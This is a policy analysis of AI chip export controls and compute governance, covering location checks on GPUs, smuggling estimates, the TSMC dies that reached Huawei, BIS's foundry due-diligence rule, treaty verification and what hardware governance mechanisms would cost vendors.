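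This could change over a decade. Suppose a rule removes 100 units of computing a year, and uncovered chips replace 10 of them in the first year and 50% more each year after that. Uncovered chips would then add 51 units in the fifth year and more than 100 in the seventh, when the rule would start to increase total computing. But if the computing that the rule removes also grows by 50% a year, leakage stays at 10%. For now, the difference in growth favours the rule, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

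### Slowing a rival state

A government that wants to slow China should care mainly about China's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of that total by the end of 2025, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. That is hard to reconcile with the cases in indictments and press reports, which alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, or a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Many of these cases are still allegations, but they would have to be wildly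 exaggerated for Nvidia's description to be accurate.

Suppose location checks halved smuggling from its 2025 level of about 480,000 H100 equivalents a year. China would lose 240,000 a year. To make up for this, Huawei would have to produce 27% more than the 880,000 expected for 2026, and it doesn't have enough memory to do that. If it produced 3% more, leakage, the share of the lost computing power that Huawei replaces, would be 11%.

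Smugglers who found GPUs too risky might instead take high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Huawei, because HBM stacks cannot respond to a location check. Location checks on accelerators would then need to be paired with stricter controls on memory.

The Act would not affect the chips already in China, but those chips will matter less each year as the world's total grows. Partial coverage can therefore still slow China relative to the United States, even if none of those chips are recovered.

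### Stopping smuggling

Substitution hardly matters if the rule's aim is to stop chip smuggling. A Chinese laboratory that gives up on smuggled B300s and buys Ascend chips instead has done what the rule intends, even if its total computing power stays the same.

The rule's value depends on whether it covers the chips that smugglers want. Smugglers increasingly prefer new chips, and Epoch AI assumes that Blackwell chips made up roughly half of those smuggled in 2025. The rule's coverage of smuggled chips could therefore rise faster than its coverage of all installed chips. The main gap is still the chips that smugglers buy inside the United States.

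Older methods, such as comparing customs records, would still be useful for chips outside the rule. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing these records costs little and works whether or not a chip can answer a ping, but it reveals only a route and doesn't identify the chips or the smugglers.

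### Verifying a treaty

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of Grok 4's. A violator using H100s would have to run 167,000 of them for 100 days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to keep unaccounted computing below 167,000 H100 equivalents, or about 0.8% of the world's 20 million. A rule that covered every American-designed chip could still leave 3%, or 600,000 H100 equivalents, unaccounted for. The 167,000 limit assumes the worst case, in which one developer pools every missing chip, but a treaty between rivals has to allow for that.

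Growth doesn't help here as it does with the other aims, because a cheater can do as much with old uncovered chips as before, and more if training methods improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of such a treaty into preventing cheating at monitored sites, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Seventeen sites just under that size could together match the 167,000 H100s, if the developer could link them efficiently.

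They also compare eight treaty proposals. The table gives the number that include each measure for finding or tracking chips outside monitored sites.

| Measure | Proposals, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking chips from production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Detecting illegal chip sales | 2 |

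Two of the eight have no measure for finding hidden data centres. The usual plan is for each country to declare its existing chips when it joins. If inspectors later find undeclared chips, the country must put them under monitoring or dismantle them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because the chips come from only a few suppliers, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips each. It also suggests that inspectors could let known chips keep working, without inspecting their software, by restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Text could still pass in and out, so the chips could run finished models, but the groups could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for training.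 This could work for Ascends as well as Nvidia GPUs if inspectors could visit the site.

Other methods also work on any brand of chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres need many specialised parts besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a data centre full of chips the rule doesn't cover. It also says that well-hidden sites, including underwater ones, would be difficult to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding a run on 100,000 H100 equivalents under water is feasible but demanding. Maintaining the site and hiding its construction would be much easier in a mine, though the finished site might be easier to detect.

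A treaty would also have to cover the United States, which wrote the Chip Security Act. China would be unlikely to accept checks on its own data centres while those in the United States, which hold 72% of AI computing, had none. The Act could still prepare for a treaty by testing location checks and reducing the number of chips that go missing beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible today because so few factories can make them.

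## Applying the rule at the foundry

Because so few factories can make advanced chips, a government could hold the factories, instead of exporters, responsible for including a governance mechanism. TSMC would then refuse to ship any advanced AI chip without one, including startups' chips and chips sold inside the United States. The rule could eventually reach about 97% of new AI computing power, whereas the Chip Security Act would apply in countries that have about 18%. However, a foundry would struggle to confirm that a mechanism works. It can find out who its customer is and roughly how many transistors a chip has, but a location check depends on firmware that the designer can load or change later.

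### What a foundry sees during an order

1. Customer checks. The foundry learns who is placing the order and can look into its owners. US rules give foundries a vetting form for some customers. It covers whether the company is genuine, whether any party to the sale is on a government screening list, whether the final address belongs to a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.
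2. Design hand-over. The designer sends a file that describes the shapes to print in each layer of the chip. The foundry knows the process node and the size of each die. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the file any further, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds that a chip's performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway.
3. Fabrication. The foundry knows how many wafers it has made, and it can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the die and the density of the process.
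4. Packaging. The foundry or a separate packaging company joins the dies to each other and to any high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This is the first time that anyone can count the transistors in the whole product or switch on the complete chip.
5. Shipment. The foundry knows how many chips it sends and to what address. It usually doesn't know which data centre will end up with them.

A dishonest customer can order bare dies from a foundry and have another company package them into something more powerful. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that foundries had great difficulty detecting customers who misrepresented their chips' performance.

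### Whether a foundry could confirm that a mechanism works

Suppose the law required a circuit that stops a chip from running without a valid licence. If every designer had to use the same layout for the circuit, the foundry could compare the shapes in the design file with a reference copy. A match would prove that the circuit was present, but not that the rest of the chip depended on it. The designer could leave the circuit unconnected or add a hidden way around it, and only engineers who understood the whole design would be likely to notice. Petrie's proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip has the same problem. Software could count the blocks, but somebody would still have to check that each one could halt essential logic.

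Testing finished chips is more promising. A foundry prints every die of a given design with the same set of masks, which work like stencils, so a laboratory could examine a few samples closely and learn about the circuits in the whole production run. Private keys and settings differ from chip to chip, so the laboratory would have to test those on a random sample. If 1% of the chips lacked a working key, a test of 300 would find at least one of them with a probability of

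1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Independent tests have a precedent. In its January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, BIS (2026) required exporters to certify that a third party in the United States had tested the product's performance. A laboratory that can measure a chip's speed could also send it a random number and check the signature.

The results would reveal little about firmware. A foundry that inspected an H100 would find all the hardware needed to respond to a ping, even though the chip can't respond until somebody installs the right software. A laboratory could test the firmware the designer supplied that day, but the designer could sign a different version the next month.

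A duty at the foundry therefore suits licences and meters built into the silicon better than pings. For pings, the most useful step would be to record each chip's public key when the packager first switches it on. Officials would then have a registry entry for every new chip before any distributor handled it, and would know which chips should be answering pings.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

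Huawei got much of the silicon for its Ascend chips through the best-known failure of customer checks at a foundry. The United States has banned exports to Huawei since 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as if they were its own products. In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and said they yielded "millions" of dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that there were more than 2.9 million, which would make the value about $170 a die.

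That is enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each. Before packaging losses, their combined speed would equal that of about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

TSMC's customer checks did not stop the orders. Researchers at TechInsights found the dies inside Huawei's finished processors in October 2024. TSMC then immediately stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government blacklisted Sophgo, according to *TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete* on the Dutch site Tweakers.

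Part of the problem was that BIS's guidance at the time told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The 910C has two dies, each measuring about 665 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a similar process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, one of Huawei's dies would have about 44 billion transistors and look acceptable, while a packaged 910C would have about 87 billion.

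Reuters' sources said the US government was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC. The figure probably comes from the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions. Novruz (2026) reports in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million* that BIS's settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials followed the same formula. The company had made 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, and agreed to pay $252 million. In August 2026 the select committee still described TSMC's penalty as only a possibility.

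A penalty of this size might not be enough to make a foundry search hard for dishonest customers. If a foundry earned $250 million in profit on $500 million of orders, a $1 billion penalty would outweigh the profit only if the chance of discovery was above 25%. But TSMC had other reasons to be careful, since it depends on American equipment and customers. The select committee says TSMC has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

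### The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025

BIS responded with a rule that reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator under 3A090 and needs a licence for any destination in the world. BIS chose the process node as a test because the foundry can verify it immediately, whatever the customer says. In SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025), the association lists three ways to overcome the presumption, each of which depends on a statement from a different company:

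- An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip falls below the performance thresholds, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains.
- A foundry outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo can attest that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company can attest to the transistor count.

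BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and the American startup Cerebras. Its list of 24 approved packagers included TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries.

Smaller designers can become authorised without appearing on a list. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other, mostly allied, countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. Every three months the foundry sends BIS each authorised designer's name, address and vetting form, and the name and quantity of each product. Foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers. An unresolved "yes" on the form is a warning sign that the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

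Foundries have had to comply since 31 January 2025, but designers' authorised status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day can remain authorised for 180 days, until late June 2027.

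The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. A Chinese company cannot be an approved or authorised designer, and a die with 44 billion transistors exceeds the 30 billion limit. A front company in Germany with concealed Chinese owners would have a better chance of getting its orders accepted, though it would have to fill in the vetting form, appear in quarterly reports and eventually apply to BIS.

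### What happened when BIS tightened the rule

For over a year it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had full legal force. The worldwide licence requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The select committee believed that TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule, but feared that one of them might decide it no longer had to. In its August letter, the committee asked BIS either to issue guidance or to create a separate licence requirement.

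BIS did the latter in the same November 2026 rule that restricted remote access. According to National Law Review, a foundry now needs a licence to ship a 3A090 chip anywhere if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS also removed the two transistor-count routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, other countries that the US considers higher-risk, or the five countries newly subject to licensing, including Malaysia. Such a designer now generally has to be approved or authorised even for a small chip. Holland & Knight says Israeli companies cannot be authorised, so any that lack full approval face immediate disruption.

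Within three days of the rule taking effect, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was holding several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays the report and notes that TSMC has not confirmed it. Reuters' sources said TSMC had told affected Chinese customers to suspend orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they got an American licence. According to United Daily News' *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查* (2026), some of these customers can in principle order only 28- and 40-nanometre chips, without HBM or advanced packaging.

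One of Nikkei's sources complained that the rule reached far beyond data centres, to processors for smartphones and self-driving cars, and would hurt startups across Asia. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) also emphasises the threat to phones, televisions and cars. The complaint is fair for a small designer in Malaysia or Israel, but it overstates the effect on companies like Apple and Qualcomm, which BIS has approved and which can still vouch for their own chips.

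ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) reports concern in South Korea for Samsung's foundry and local packagers. BIS has sharply narrowed the approved-packager route, which companies had used as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries.

These reports suggest that a duty on a few foundries can change within days who gets chips, while the Chip Security Act would allow a year before any mechanism was due. But BIS had a head start because TSMC already had nearly two years of practice with the checks. A new circuit would take much longer, since designers would have to add it before sending their files to the foundry.

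### What the industry and lawmakers have said

No bill in Congress seems to require foundries to check for a governance mechanism. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act exempts companies that only manufacture other companies' designs. Some support for acting at the factory comes from AI treaty proposals, six of which would track chips from production. The select committee called the existing rule "indispensable" to keeping the US lead over China, but it wanted better customer checks and did not mention governance mechanisms.

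TSMC has said only that it knows about the November rule and will comply with applicable laws. It does not appear to have commented publicly on a mechanism mandate. SIA's detailed comments on the 2025 rule give a better idea of the practical objections:

- The packager has to make its statement before the foundry ships the wafers, when the final product does not exist yet. It can therefore describe only the planned package.
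- Only the company that assembles the package can check the transistor count, so BIS should not rely on companies that only test chips.
- Designs contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the factory print evenly. SIA wants BIS to leave them out of the count.
- Designers often share a wafer to make prototypes. SIA wants an exemption for these small batches, if necessary with a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers for each end user.
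- SIA also wants an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be used for training AI.

The objection about timing would also apply to a mechanism, but testing after packaging would solve it. Some of the exemptions would be risky. Ten wafers hold about 800 dies the size of those in the 910C, enough for up to 400 chips, and a designer with several front companies could order repeatedly. Instead of exempting prototypes, a rule on mechanisms might do better to have a laboratory test the mechanism on them, so that the designer could correct a mistake before paying for full production.

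### Small dies, older processes and SMIC

A chip's transistor count is easier to verify than its performance, but it is only a rough guide to that performance. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of roughly 15,800. A chip that used its transistors equally well would reach the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800 with about 24 billion. Its packager could truthfully report fewer than 30 billion, and the foundry would have no warning that the chip needed a licence. Even SIA's proposed limit of 10 billion would allow a TPP of nearly 2,000 at a high performance density, which is enough for 3A090 to cover a data-centre chip. SIA offers to limit that exemption to chips without HBM or a comparable connection, and such chips would be much less useful for large models.

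Splitting a design into smaller dies does not get it under the transistor limit if the dies share a package, because the rule counts all the transistors in the package. A designer could still sell the pieces as separate packages. Three chips with 27 billion transistors each would together match one H100, and each would fall below the 30-billion limit, though data would move between them more slowly. Avoiding the 3A090 performance thresholds as well would take about ten pieces, each with a TPP below 1,600. A foundry rule on mechanisms should therefore set a lower transistor limit or also count chips designed to work together on one board.

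Chips from older processes fall outside the presumption, but most are weak. Google's first tensor processing unit, made on a 28-nanometre process, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a TPP of 736, less than a twentieth of an H100's. Light-based chips could be an exception, because they gain little from newer processes.

The most important gap is SMIC, which would not enforce an American mandate. A stricter rule at TSMC would push more Chinese designers towards SMIC. But while HBM is scarce, this would mostly shift chips not covered by the rule from one Chinese company to another.

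### Agreement from Taiwan and South Korea

The United States can already put pressure on foreign foundries through the foreign direct product rule, and it can enforce a rule about paperwork this way. A rule about governance mechanisms would also require inspecting confidential designs or testing samples in Taiwan and South Korea, which the Taiwanese and South Korean governments would have to allow. If Washington acted without their permission, foundries would have more reason to replace American tools over time. SIA already warns that customers are "designing out" American technology in response to export controls.

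Taiwan is moving closer to the American position. Its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that the government plans to add advanced chips and AI servers to its controlled goods list, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Shipping them to China without permission would then become a crime. He gave no date, and the plan would restrict where chips are shipped without regulating the circuits they contain.

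TSMC is investing $265 billion in American factories. Chips made there would fall directly under US law, so Congress could require tests without Taiwan's consent. But designers could keep ordering from Taiwan unless the requirement applied there too.

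## What a mandate on every vendor would cost

A duty at the foundry could reach nearly every advanced chip that TSMC makes, but none of SMIC's. Closing that gap would take a universal mandate requiring every vendor's advanced AI chips to carry a governance mechanism, wherever companies design, make or sell them. A mandate for only a location check would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide, or a few dollars per chip. A mechanism in the silicon might cost each vendor tens of millions of dollars for every new design and take four or five years to arrive. Nvidia could easily afford that, but a startup might not survive it. A bigger obstacle than the expense is that China and the United States would each have to accept a mechanism on their own chips that the other could check.

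### Location checks through firmware

IAPS estimated a cost of less than $1 million over several years in its 2024 study, and later $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, according to Transformer. The estimates can't be for the same system, because at $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for only ten servers for four years. The lower figure would suit a small network for monitoring a few risky borders. The 2024 study's worked example was of that kind, and concerned whether ping times could distinguish chips in Japan from chips in China.

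A universal mandate might need more landmarks than either estimate allows for, because it would also have to locate chips inside the United States and China. An implementation outline by IAPS cites one study that used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe to within 100 km, and another that used 450 for similar precision in the United States. If covering the whole world took 2,000 landmarks, they would cost $50 million a year, or $2.50 for each of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. The assumed price per server may be too high, since the demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers and an operator could rent much of the network. Hoefer's prediction that tracking chips would take "vast infrastructure" looks exaggerated for a rough location check.

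The firmware itself should be cheap for Nvidia. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think it would be much work, and IAPS has estimated that the feature could be ready in as little as six months. Twenty engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million over that time. Nvidia has already paid for much of this work in developing Fleet Intelligence, which it gives away. Other vendors may have more work to do. If a vendor's chips have no private key in the silicon, firmware alone can't make the check secure, and the vendor would have to add a key to its next design.

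Data centres would have costs too. According to the IAPS outline, most accelerators can't run the whole check alone, so the server's main processor has to relay the signed messages, and owners have to let the pings through their firewalls. Landmarks would typically ping each chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply. If a chip still looked out of place, the system's operator would compare readings over hours or days before accusing anybody. If 1,000 data centres each spent a tenth of a $200,000-a-year engineer's time on these checks, the total would be $20 million a year, more than IAPS's highest estimate for the landmark servers.

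CSET concluded in September 2026 that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would find for the money. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not beat pings in any of them. This is plausible, because each inspection costs about as much as the last, whereas a landmark can check another thousand chips for almost nothing. If an inspection cost $10,000, visiting 1,000 sites four times a year would cost $40 million. The result is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, but the cheaper method could still miss a lot of smuggling.

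Pings miss chips that are not switched on, and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that they give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Employees used to cover that stage by watching a production run and following the sealed crates to their destination, which Semiconductor Engineering calls expensive and open to abuse. Avellar suggests using pings as a first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a smuggler could stage it or fake it with AI.

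A mandate would also require someone to run the servers. Nvidia runs the service behind Fleet Intelligence, but it profits from the sales that the tool is meant to police. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends a third party certified by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. Avellar points out that BIS has no system for accrediting private auditors to carry out inspections, so the government would have to pay for one as well.

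### What the official estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the Chip Security Act in May 2026, after the House committee approved it. The office expected BIS to need ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031. The annual cost is about half a percent of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027. If the staff had to grow in proportion to the computing covered, from 18% of the world's total to all of it, BIS would need about 56 people at a cost of $13 million a year. This scaling is crude, since much of the work is writing rules and handling licences.

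The cost to companies is harder to find in the estimate. The office says that one duty, answering BIS's requests for information, would cost them less than $214 million a year. This duty applies only to companies that handle advanced chips without needing a licence. The $214 million figure is the legal threshold for a significant mandate on the private sector, and the real cost is probably far lower because the office expects companies to have the information already.

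The $214 million estimate for the Act does not include what the mechanisms themselves would cost exporters, so it is not the Act's cost to industry. Companies already need a licence to export these chips and have no right to get one, so a new condition on the licence doesn't count as a mandate under budget law.

A universal mandate would change this, because it would also cover chips sold within the United States, which need no export licence. The Congressional Budget Office would then probably have to count the mechanism as a cost to the private sector. An extra $36 on each of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 would reach the threshold.

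### Mechanisms in silicon

A renewable licence or a meter that resists a determined owner needs new circuits. The silicon would cost very little. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would take up half a percent of an H100's transistors, so if a die cost $500 to make, they would add about $2.50. Nearly all the expense is in engineers' time and delay:

1. **Specification.** Governments and vendors agree on what the mechanism must do, which attacks it must withstand and who may issue a licence.
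2. **Design.** Each vendor fits the circuits into its own chip and writes the software that controls them.
3. **Verification.** Engineers simulate the design to check that the mechanism works, that an owner can't get round it and that it won't stop the chip by mistake. If they find an error after the foundry has made its masks, they may have to pay for new ones and wait months for the corrected chips.
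4. **Manufacture.** The foundry makes the chips and the packager records their keys.
5. **Independent testing.** A laboratory tries to break the mechanism.
6. **Repair.** The vendor deals with flaws that turn up after it has sold the chips.

Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. If governments agreed on a specification by the end of 2027, which is optimistic, the first chips built to it would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. Certification could add another year. For a year or two after that, chips sold earlier would still provide a large share of the world's computing power, as with the Chip Security Act.

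Vendors could reduce the cost by copying most of the circuit from one generation to the next. The first delay would be harder to shorten, because a vendor with a nearly finished chip would have to reopen the design or wait for the next chip.

### Certification and repairs

The closest existing model for independent testing is security certification. FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard for products that store cryptographic keys, and Common Criteria is an international scheme for security products in general. In both, the vendor pays an accredited laboratory to examine the product, and a government body reviews the findings. The total bill depends heavily on the product and the level of assurance, but is commonly tens of thousands to several hundred thousand dollars. The process often takes more than a year, and vendors seeking FIPS 140-3 certificates have spent much of that time waiting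 for the government's review.

A governance mechanism would probably be towards the expensive end. Most certified products protect their owner from outsiders, but this one would have to resist the owner, who can keep the chip in a laboratory and attack it for years. Bank cards are a closer comparison, since a card's chip has to protect the data on it from a thief who has the card.

Even so, the wait could cost more than the tests. A startup that expected to sell 2,000 chips a year at $25,000 each would postpone $75 million of sales if it had to wait 18 months for a certificate. By then Nvidia might have released a faster chip. Governments could avoid some of this cost by letting vendors sell chips during the review, but chips with a flawed circuit might then be in use before the laboratory found the flaw.

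Certification doesn't rule out serious flaws. In 2017 researchers found that attackers could work out private keys generated by some chips from the German company Infineon, although affected products had been certified under both Common Criteria and the previous version of FIPS 140. Estonia alone had about 750,000 affected identity cards and had to move them to a different kind of key.

What a repair costs depends on where the flaw is:

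- A vendor can correct firmware with an update, if owners install it. A certificate usually applies to one version of a product, so the corrected version may need another review while the flawed one stays in use.
- If an attacker extracts one chip's key, which Tee and Happel consider a weakness of ping-based checks, the verifier can stop trusting that key. If the vendor's own signing key leaks, every chip that depends on it is in doubt.
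- Nobody can patch a circuit. The vendor can replace the chips or leave the flaw in place. Replacing just 1% of a million chips at $25,000 each would cost $250 million.

A mandate would have to specify who pays in that last case. If vendors had to replace every flawed chip, they would have good reason to choose the simplest mechanism the rule allowed, which might be a good thing. Otherwise, governments might have to accept a broken mechanism until the chips wore out.

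### The burden on small vendors

Suppose that a mechanism in silicon costs a vendor $20 million. That is an illustration rather than an estimate, but it is easy to see how the bill could get there. Thirty engineers working for 18 months at $300,000 a year would cost $13.5 million, testing might cost $1.5 million, and a prudent company could set aside $5 million for repairs. Most of this is the same however many chips the vendor sells, so the cost per chip is

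$20 million ÷ number of chips.

Fortune (2026) reports that a startup buying its own hardware can pay more than $25,000 per GPU. The last column of the table uses that price for every vendor, although some Chinese chips cost less.

| Vendor | Chips | Added cost per chip | Share of a $25,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, expected output in 2026 | 5.9 million | $3.40 | 0.01% |
| Huawei, expected output in 2026 | 1.5 million | $13 | 0.05% |
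| Large vendor (example) | 1 million | $20 | 0.08% |
| Cambricon, target for 2026 | 500,000 | $40 | 0.16% |
| Startup (example) | 2,000 | $10,000 | 40% |

The figures for Nvidia and Huawei are somewhat too low because each company sells several designs and would have to adapt the mechanism to all of them. Doubling or tripling the figures would make no practical difference.

If hardware were 80% of the cost of a job, a 40% rise in the startup's hardware prices would raise its customers' cost per job by 32%. Most of them would probably buy from Nvidia instead. The rule would lose no coverage, because Nvidia's chips would carry the mechanism too. But the market would have fewer competitors, and Nvidia would face less pressure on its prices.

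The paperwork would also favour large companies. Nvidia created three senior posts in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security. A startup with a few dozen employees could not fill equivalent posts or inspect customers' sites as Nvidia does.

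### Relief for small firms and the gap it reopens

The simplest relief is an exemption for vendors that sell few chips, but a few chips can provide a lot of computing power. Two thousand chips as fast as an H100 would have a combined TPP of about 32 million, more than twice the limit in the remote-access rule. If Neurophos's T100 performed as projected, 2,000 T100s would have the same TPP as about 238,000 H100s. That is more than the 167,000 H100s needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days, though the T100 is not designed for training. So any exemption should depend on the total computing power a vendor sells. It should also combine the sales of sister companies, or a vendor could stay exempt by selling the same design through ten subsidiaries.

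A temporary exemption has a similar weakness. If startups had three years to comply, the chips they sold in that time would have no governance mechanism for as long as they were in use, like the GPUs sold before the Chip Security Act.

Startups could cut their costs by sharing the design work, which would leave no gap in the mandate's coverage. Suppose a common security circuit covered $15 million of the $20 million, and ten startups split the bill. Each would pay $1.5 million for the circuit and $5 million to fit and test it. The total of $6.5 million, spread over 2,000 chips, is $3,250 per chip. This is still a lot, but it is about a third of the original cost. However, a flaw in the common circuit would affect all ten companies at once. Nvidia objects to the same kind of single point of failure in kill switches.

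Governments could instead pay the whole $20 million for each startup. For ten startups this would cost $200 million, which a levy of $34 on each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would cover. The expense would be negligible for Nvidia, but the company might well object to paying for its competitors' compliance.

The cheapest option is to ask less of small vendors. A startup could begin with a firmware location check or audits, and add stronger circuits only after it had sold a set amount of computing power. Officials would at least know roughly where the early chips were. For anti-smuggling rules, this seems better than an exemption, but it would not be enough for a treaty that depended on meters.

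### Who would write the standard

If Commerce wrote the standard and told Huawei to comply, Huawei would refuse, so the mandate would not cover every vendor in practice. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that AI policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories and countries. A mandate that only American and allied vendors followed would create such a disadvantage if the mechanism were expensive, though it could still cover about 97% of new computing power.

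Governments might share a standard through an arrangement like Common Criteria, under which about 30 countries recognise certain certificates from one another's laboratories. China is far from doing so, since it is not one of those countries and has its own encryption standards and certification system. Transformer reports that American industry groups have asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislates. An international version of that review could easily take longer than designing the chips.

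The two governments could agree on a test instead of a circuit. The test might require a chip to prove its identity, answer a fresh random number within a set time, and fail if somebody had tampered with its key. Each country could then use its own encryption and design. This would work well enough for location checks but would be much harder for meters, because a meter's reading is useful only if both sides trust the circuit that produced it.

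### Who would inspect Chinese vendors

The United States would want to verify that Huawei's chips carried a working mechanism. Sending American engineers into Huawei's design offices would expose trade secrets, and China would presumably demand the same access to Nvidia. The obvious alternative is to test samples in a laboratory that both governments trust, perhaps in a third country. Inspectors would have to pick the samples at random from working data centres, since a vendor could prepare special chips for the tests.

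Reciprocal testing would be awkward for the United States, because a laboratory skilled enough to find a hidden way around the mechanism would also learn a lot about the rest of the chip. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, so it would have to make an exception even to send samples there.

Tests on samples also can't detect a batch of chips that Huawei never declares. Inspectors would need to compare the number of declared chips with the wafers SMIC processed and the high-bandwidth memory CXMT supplied. As long as memory is Huawei's bottleneck, counting it may be the best way to find undeclared chips, although smuggled stacks would not appear in CXMT's records.

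Location checks would be less precise inside China. IAPS warns that China's internet filters and the layout of its networks may delay messages or send them along unusual routes. This hardly matters for catching smugglers, because the verifier only needs to know whether a chip is still in the country where it should be, such as Malaysia. Under a universal mandate, the verifier would also need to tell one part of China from another.

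The IAPS design can combine readings from many landmarks and still give an accurate result if an attacker controls some of them, which would suit two governments that distrust each other. It would not be reliable if one government controlled most of the landmarks, so each might prefer to run its own set and do its own calculation. Because landmarks would have to be fairly close to the chips, China and the United States would each have to host servers that report to the other's government.

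### Why Beijing or Washington would accept

Beijing has little reason to accept the American proposals as they stand. Its regulator called Nvidia in over the H20 when Washington was merely discussing location tracking. To accept a mechanism on Huawei's chips as well, it would probably insist on at least these conditions:

- The same rule applies to data centres in the United States.
- The mechanism cannot slow or stop a chip, at least without China's consent.
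- China gets something in return.

Better chips are the most obvious thing to offer China. In May 2025 Washington agreed to allow large exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in return for strict security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). But neither country has a company like Huawei to protect. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the American decision to sell H200s to China would help Chinese companies in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's drive to replace American technology. Chips would therefore be a weaker incentive for China, and would become weaker still as Huawei improves.

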